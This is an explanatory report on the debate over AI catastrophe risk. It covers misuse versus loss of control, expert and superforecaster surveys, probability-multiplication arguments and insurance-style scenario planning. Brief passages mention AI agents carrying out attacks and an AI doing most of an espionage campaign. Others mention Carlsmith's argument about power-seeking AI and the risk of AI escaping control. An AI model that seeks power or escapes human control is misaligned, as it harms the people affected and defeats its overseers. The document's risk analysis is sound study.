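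In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain that tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms. Extinction does not dominate research on AI safety either. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers in the field. Only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical safeguards.

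The distraction charge is stronger when applied to news coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the agents' attacks in the summer of 2026 received orders of magnitude less attention than Jacob Coxon's resignation and his prediction that AI might kill everyone. The economist Tim Harford makes a broader complaint in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), arguing that people may neglect dangers such as war, pandemics, climate change and financial collapse because they are busy worrying about AI.

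Those who worry about catastrophe can reply that many measures would help with both kinds of harm. Compulsory incident reports, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers would be useful against a biased benefits program as well as a rogue agent. But the laws that governments pass do not always address both. California's SB 53 covers only large developers of frontier models, so it would not have applied to software like the Dutch tax authority's.

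### Disasters that people recover from

On the remaining view, AI may help to cause terrible events, but their effects would not be permanent. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* calls these "crisis risks", which could bring panic and loss of life but not the end of civilisation. Its examples include hackers using AI to exploit the ageing code behind websites everywhere.

Some people who fear much worse outcomes in the long term still expect a disaster from human misuse first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP that human misuse was the higher risk for the next year or two, according to Gulf News. He also said it might take a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" to make governments act.

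A good deal of historical evidence supports this view. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but European civilisation survived. The cities of West Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945, yet within about ten years both countries were producing more than before the war. People rebuild quickly when enough survivors know how and can get help from places that escaped the damage.

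Supporters of this position may reject less of the argument than they realise. A global catastrophe does not have to be permanent, so someone who expects only recoverable disasters can still believe that misused AI could cause a global catastrophe.

The more worried side doubts that past recoveries are a good guide to the future. Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so any history people can read will be a history of survival. A recoverable disaster can also lead to something harder to reverse. In February 1933 a fire gutted the German parliament building, and the next day Hitler's government used it as the excuse for a decree suspending basic rights, which it never restored. The Nazi regime fell only after other countries defeated it in a war that killed tens of millions of people. A frightened public might give a government similar powers after a large attack that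 involved AI.

Another dispute concerns who bears the burden of proof. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* points out that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems tolerable. But the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. The article offers the Manhattan Project as a model. In 1942 the project's scientists feared that an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose heat too fast for that to happen, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

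The Manhattan Project example supports the moderate view less than it seems to. Before the first nuclear test, scientists looked for good evidence that it would not ignite the atmosphere, rather than waiting for proof that it would. AI developers have no comparable calculation, because no established theory predicts what a more capable model will do. Strictly following the example would require them to show that a model was safe before building it, while ignoring the example means hoping that the first failures will be small.

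In *We're all going to die*, a political scientist who writes the newsletter hegemon distrusts chief executives' claims about doom and thinks that precise percentages create an illusion of knowledge. But he argues that even a minuscule chance of catastrophe would justify serious discussion because the consequences are so large. His argument seems to justify research and cheap precautions. It does not justify expensive ones, because almost any policy, including the precautions themselves, carries some small chance of disaster.

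### Self-interest

Each camp accuses the other of arguing for its own benefit. The companies that warn about AI have something to gain. GZERO Media notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public when their leaders issued warnings, and that frightening claims make a product sound powerful. Calling for a slower pace also suited firms struggling to finance and build data centres.

The companies can also sell protection. Mint's *Futile to resist* describes how both firms released models that could find and exploit security flaws, then launched schemes offering organisations subsidised help with defence. Anthropic committed up to 100 million dollars in credits for its models. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that the public should be wary of companies "selling risk management while increasing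 systemic risk".

The behavior of AI company employees is hard to reconcile with the theory that companies warn about AI as marketing. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their own staff from talking about it, and that the most worried employees would not keep resigning in order to speak. This is a good argument that the employees are sincere, but a weaker one that their employers are. A chief executive might welcome vague warnings about the power of AI and still dislike a specific warning about his own company.

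People who play the danger down have at least as much money at stake as people who warn about it. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the president of OpenAI, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want regulation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the industry its chips, has been one of the leading opponents of a slowdown. Brockman's position is hard to explain by financial interest, because Sam Altman, the head of the same company, publicly agreed in September that development should slow.

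The blogger oliviahelens suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true.

A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it, as makers of smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire. Tobacco companies had an obvious reason to deny that smoking caused cancer, but it was by comparing deaths among smokers and non-smokers that doctors refuted them. A motive is a reason to give less weight to a claim that nobody else can check. This applies to Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign. It applies much less to the break-in at Hugging Face, which the victim detected independently.

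Narayanan and Kapoor complain that almost everyone assumes people who warn about AI risk are either right or lying, when their warnings might be "sincere but simply wrong".

### Where evidence could change minds

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out whether the two sides differ mainly in their values, in which case more evidence would do little to bring them together. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values.

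They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 82 per cent of these, the two conclusions were incompatible. For those pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, those that did not depend on another disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the arguments |
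|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides mention present facts most often but seldom disagree about them. Forecasts make up only about a tenth of their statements and a quarter of their disagreements. Values matter less than one might expect in such a bitter argument, and definitions account for the small remainder.

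Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one, and whether countermeasures can catch up with a threat that allows no second attempt, as they have with earlier threats.

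These results come from what guests chose to say publicly on one podcast, which favours scientific and technical arguments. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which supports the accuracy of the extraction but does not show that the guests were representative. The study also compared views on existential risk in general, not on misuse by governments. Critics who put present harm first are partly arguing about whose suffering deserves attention now, so a similar study of their dispute might well find more disagreement about values.

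Whether progress is gradual is the easiest question to investigate. LeCun's side gains support if each new model is only slightly better than the last at dangerous tasks, while a sudden jump counts against it, as the jump in hacking ability did for Narayanan and Kapoor.

Whether defences keep up can also be measured, at least for software. The Hindustan Times article cites speculation that the number of newly reported security flaws could soon rise tenfold, to about 480,000 a year. That would be good if firms repaired the flaws before attackers could use them, and very bad otherwise. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists some open questions, including how plentiful the flaws are and whether AI will find the subtle ones. For biology, governments could use exercises to measure how long it takes to detect a new germ and produce a vaccine, without waiting for an attack.

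Recovery is the hardest question to study. Smaller disasters offer some evidence, but one country's recovery from a week without power does not show that the world could recover from a year without it. Moderates can still say in advance what would change their minds. Naam says he would reconsider his support for wide access if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That condition does not cover a model used by a government, which could do enormous damage even if the model posed no such risk by itself.

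New evidence may affect onlookers more than it affects the people already arguing. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which small groups of experts with opposing views spent months working through their differences. The experts traced their disagreement to causes and forecasts but still ended up almost as far apart as they began.

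## How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from less than one in a thousand to about one in two. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions. "Catastrophe" may mean a very costly cyberattack, the death of a tenth of humanity, or extinction. The estimates also cover different time periods, and many combine misuse with AI escaping control. The largest studies did not include a question about how likely governments or companies are to cause a global catastrophe by misusing AI, so the closest figures come from related questions.

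### A survey of 272 specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 people from 37 countries who work on the dangers of AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research. Almost half worked at universities, and only nine at leading AI companies.

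The researchers divided AI risk into 24 kinds, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each kind, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to measure, such as a total surveillance state.

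The experts rated two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
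| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. The experts thought practical measures would cut the risk from such a race by more than half, and would cut the risks from weapons and cyberattacks and from power centralisation by about two-fifths. One expert called power centralisation stubborn because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. The researchers deliberately left the measures vague, so each expert imagined a different set, and the estimates are weak evidence of what any particular law would achieve.

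Only some of this risk is misuse by governments or companies. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers lone attackers as well as national weapons programmes. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair sharing of AI's benefits, which may not involve anyone seizing power. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI can do, whether or not anyone intended it.

The threshold is also too low to imply a worldwide disaster. Hurricane Katrina did about 125 billion dollars of damage in 2005, and an AI-assisted cyberattack that did as much would count as catastrophic. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, far fewer than the tenth of humanity in Grey and Segerie's definition. The 21 per cent figure for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not the chance of a global catastrophe.

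The figures may be too high even for the harm they describe. The experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and the devaluation of human creativity, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe even after practical measures. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each. The figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise a lot. If nine people said 1 per cent and one said 91 per cent, the average would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

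The ratings also cannot be added up. Eighteen of the 24 risks scored at least 10 per cent under business as usual, but nobody asked the experts how likely it was that at least one would happen. The same event could count under several headings. For example, an engineered germ would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

### What trained forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on a particular danger. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years.

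The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates from a different panel, which answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey used the same threshold but asked about two scenarios for AI in 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

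| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2022 figures come from a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction.

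Participants spent four months exchanging arguments and could win money for persuasive ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, since wrong forecasts about events decades away were unlikely to embarrass them.

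It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the institute rewarded people who accurately predicted the other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have predicted well just because they already knew one another's views.

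The experts were not a neutral sample either. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as saying that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers. People who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its risks and to spend months on a tournament about them.

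The 2026 panel also forecast much smaller disasters. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050, and at most a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a chance of nearly 25 per cent to disasters from weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. They counted more kinds of harm than the 2026 panel did, but they still seem more worried.

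### Faster progress than expected

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2022 the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups had overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not cautious about every invention.

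The tournament gives little evidence that experts underestimate the risk of catastrophe too. Participants who did well on the resolved questions were just as worried about existential risk as those who did badly. The resolved AI questions mostly concerned test scores, but a catastrophe also depends on whether somebody uses AI to do harm and whether anybody can stop them. Better AI may help the defenders as well.

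Readers who think the experts expect AI to progress too slowly can use the 2026 forecast for rapid progress, in which the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 10 per cent instead of 2. That is a large increase, but the experts still think such a catastrophe is unlikely. When the institute asked the superforecasters in 2022 to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, the median chance of extinction by 2100 among those who answered also rose, from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent.

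Combining the slow and rapid rows into one forecast requires a probability for each kind of future, which has been hard to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute had to reword a result in *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that the question had asked panellists to predict each other's answers. The panel finished its forecasts a month before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed some panellists' views.

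### Misuse or escape from control

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Gulf News. He was defending his former colleague Jacob Coxon. His wording suggests he meant AI acting against people rather than a government using it. His figure is more than three times the 2022 experts' median estimate for extinction, and it covers a much shorter period. He may know things about unreleased models that they did not, but he published no calculation for others to check.

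Stuart Russell considers misuse the larger risk for the next year or two, which is compatible with Hubinger's view, although it sounds like the opposite. Russell's example was a terrorist attack, and he said that fears of extinction do not concern current systems. He expects the greater danger to come later, from AI that could use robots to spread new germs or hack early-warning systems to start a nuclear war. His remark is therefore not evidence that governments are the most likely culprits.

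Other estimates are also specific to one cause. Christiano's 15 per cent within three years is for loss of control. The 23 per cent that nonplus gives for a handful of people controlling the future is for misuse, and assumes that AI obeys them. Adding the two would make no sense, because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions.

The institute's catastrophe forecasts cover both causes. Panellists most often expected the smaller disasters to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from failures involving military systems. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

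One of the panel's questions relates more closely to misuse by governments. The median expert saw about a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the experts expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay at about two, China and Russia. A democracy can fail for reasons other than AI, and most failed democracies have later had another chance at democracy, so the forecast covers national disasters that might or might not spread to other countries.

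### Multiplying the premises

Another approach is to give each premise of the argument a probability and multiply the probabilities. The figures below are invented, and each is the probability that a premise is true if the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| A state or company has AI able to do harm on a world scale | 0.5 |
| Somebody misuses or corrupts it, or it becomes unstable | 0.5 |
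| The restraints fail | 0.3 |
| The harm is global | 0.2 |

The product is 0.015, or 1.5 per cent, for a single route to catastrophe, such as an engineered germ. If there were five independent routes, each with the same probability, the chance of escaping all five would be 0.985 to the fifth power, or about 92.7 per cent. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe would then be about 7 per cent.

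The routes would probably not be independent. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the total probability would be 1.5 per cent, the same as for one route. If they shared the first three premises and differed only in whether the harm became global, the total would be about 5 per cent.

Dependence between the steps of a single route can matter more. The 0.3 chance that restraints fail might be reasonable for an average case of misuse, but 0.6 may be fairer if the culprit is a government that controls the police and the courts. A state able to defeat its own restraints may also be more able to harm other countries, so the last figure might rise to 0.4. The product would then be 6 per cent, four times the original 1.5 per cent. If AI able to do the damage also made defences much better, restraints might fail only one time in ten, and the product would fall to 0.5 per cent.

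The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a real calculation of this kind about AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes. Hadshar's post lists his first four premises:

1. By 2070 people can afford to build AI able to plan and act strategically: 65 per cent.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use it: 80 per cent.
3. Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that still looks attractive: 40 per cent.
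4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth: 65 per cent.

These multiply to about 14 per cent, and further steps lowered his estimate of an existential catastrophe to 5 per cent. About a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent without changing the structure of the argument.

Splitting a catastrophe into many steps and multiplying their probabilities can make it look too unlikely, because every added step lowers the result and people hesitate to call any step 99 per cent certain. For example, someone might give laws, employees and rivals each a 50 per cent chance of failing to restrain misuse, and calculate a 12.5 per cent chance that all three fail. If a single cause, such as a frightened parliament, would make all three fail together, the right answer is closer to 50 per cent.

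Detail can also make a danger seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked others how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, and people find a story easier to believe when it includes reasons. A vivid account of an AI coup can have the same effect.

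### Whether such numbers are unscientific

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages of this kind are "absolutely unscientific". He has a good case, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to check them against. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain can check how often it rained on days with that forecast.

Estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but nobody had tested this. Definitions can matter too. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22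 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The sceptics gave a higher figure, 1 per cent, when asked instead about the death of more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years.

The usual reply is that decisions imply odds whether or not anyone states them. As an invented example, suppose a precaution costs 1 billion dollars and would halve the chance of a 1 trillion dollar disaster. A government that cares only about the average cost and rejects the precaution is acting as if the chance were below 0.2 per cent. If the government believes the chance is 1 per cent, it has made a mistake that writing the number down would reveal.

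This justifies making estimates, but it does not make them reliable. The government in the example needs to know only whether the chance is above 0.2 per cent, so it would make the same decision at 5 per cent as at 20. A far more expensive precaution, such as stopping AI development for years, might be worthwhile at 20 per cent but not at 5, and the available estimates are too unreliable to show which figure is closer.

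### Insurance for disasters that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to improve the estimates: have people describe a disaster before they judge how likely it is, because analysts cannot give a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. It also warns against assuming that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible.

Their model is an exercise in which the American government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning in September 2023. The instructions specified 100 pounds of explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but the insurers could estimate their losses by looking up which buildings and workers they covered downwind.

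Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, and to ask for probabilities too:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario, including what could have prevented the disaster.
2. A separate group with experience of insurance estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. That group also revises its estimates as real incidents occur.
4. The agency combines the results, publishes them and writes another scenario.

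Keeping the two groups separate prevents anyone from judging the likelihood of their own story. The simplest version of the calculation multiplies how often an event happens by its average cost. A disaster expected once in 200 years that would cost 500 billion dollars (invented figures) has an expected cost of 2.5 billion dollars a year, which a government could compare with the price of preventing it. Carpenter and colleagues' full model also includes how widely losses might vary, because an average doesn't show the possibility of a ruinous year.

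Writing out the steps could reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a scenario that needs six unlikely things to happen looks less likely on paper than in conversation. The Polish example suggests that writing out the steps could also make such a scenario look more likely. The insurers would know much less about AI than about Atlanta, where they had records of every building they covered. The method therefore seems more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its probability.

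It would also be hard to apply to misuse by governments. Insurance policies commonly exclude war, so underwriters have little experience of pricing it, and a public agency would be unlikely to publish a scenario in which its own president uses AI to stay in power. Carpenter and colleagues say that an insurer or a non-profit organisation could write the scenarios instead. Either would be freer to name a government as the culprit, but would know less about what that government's systems can do.
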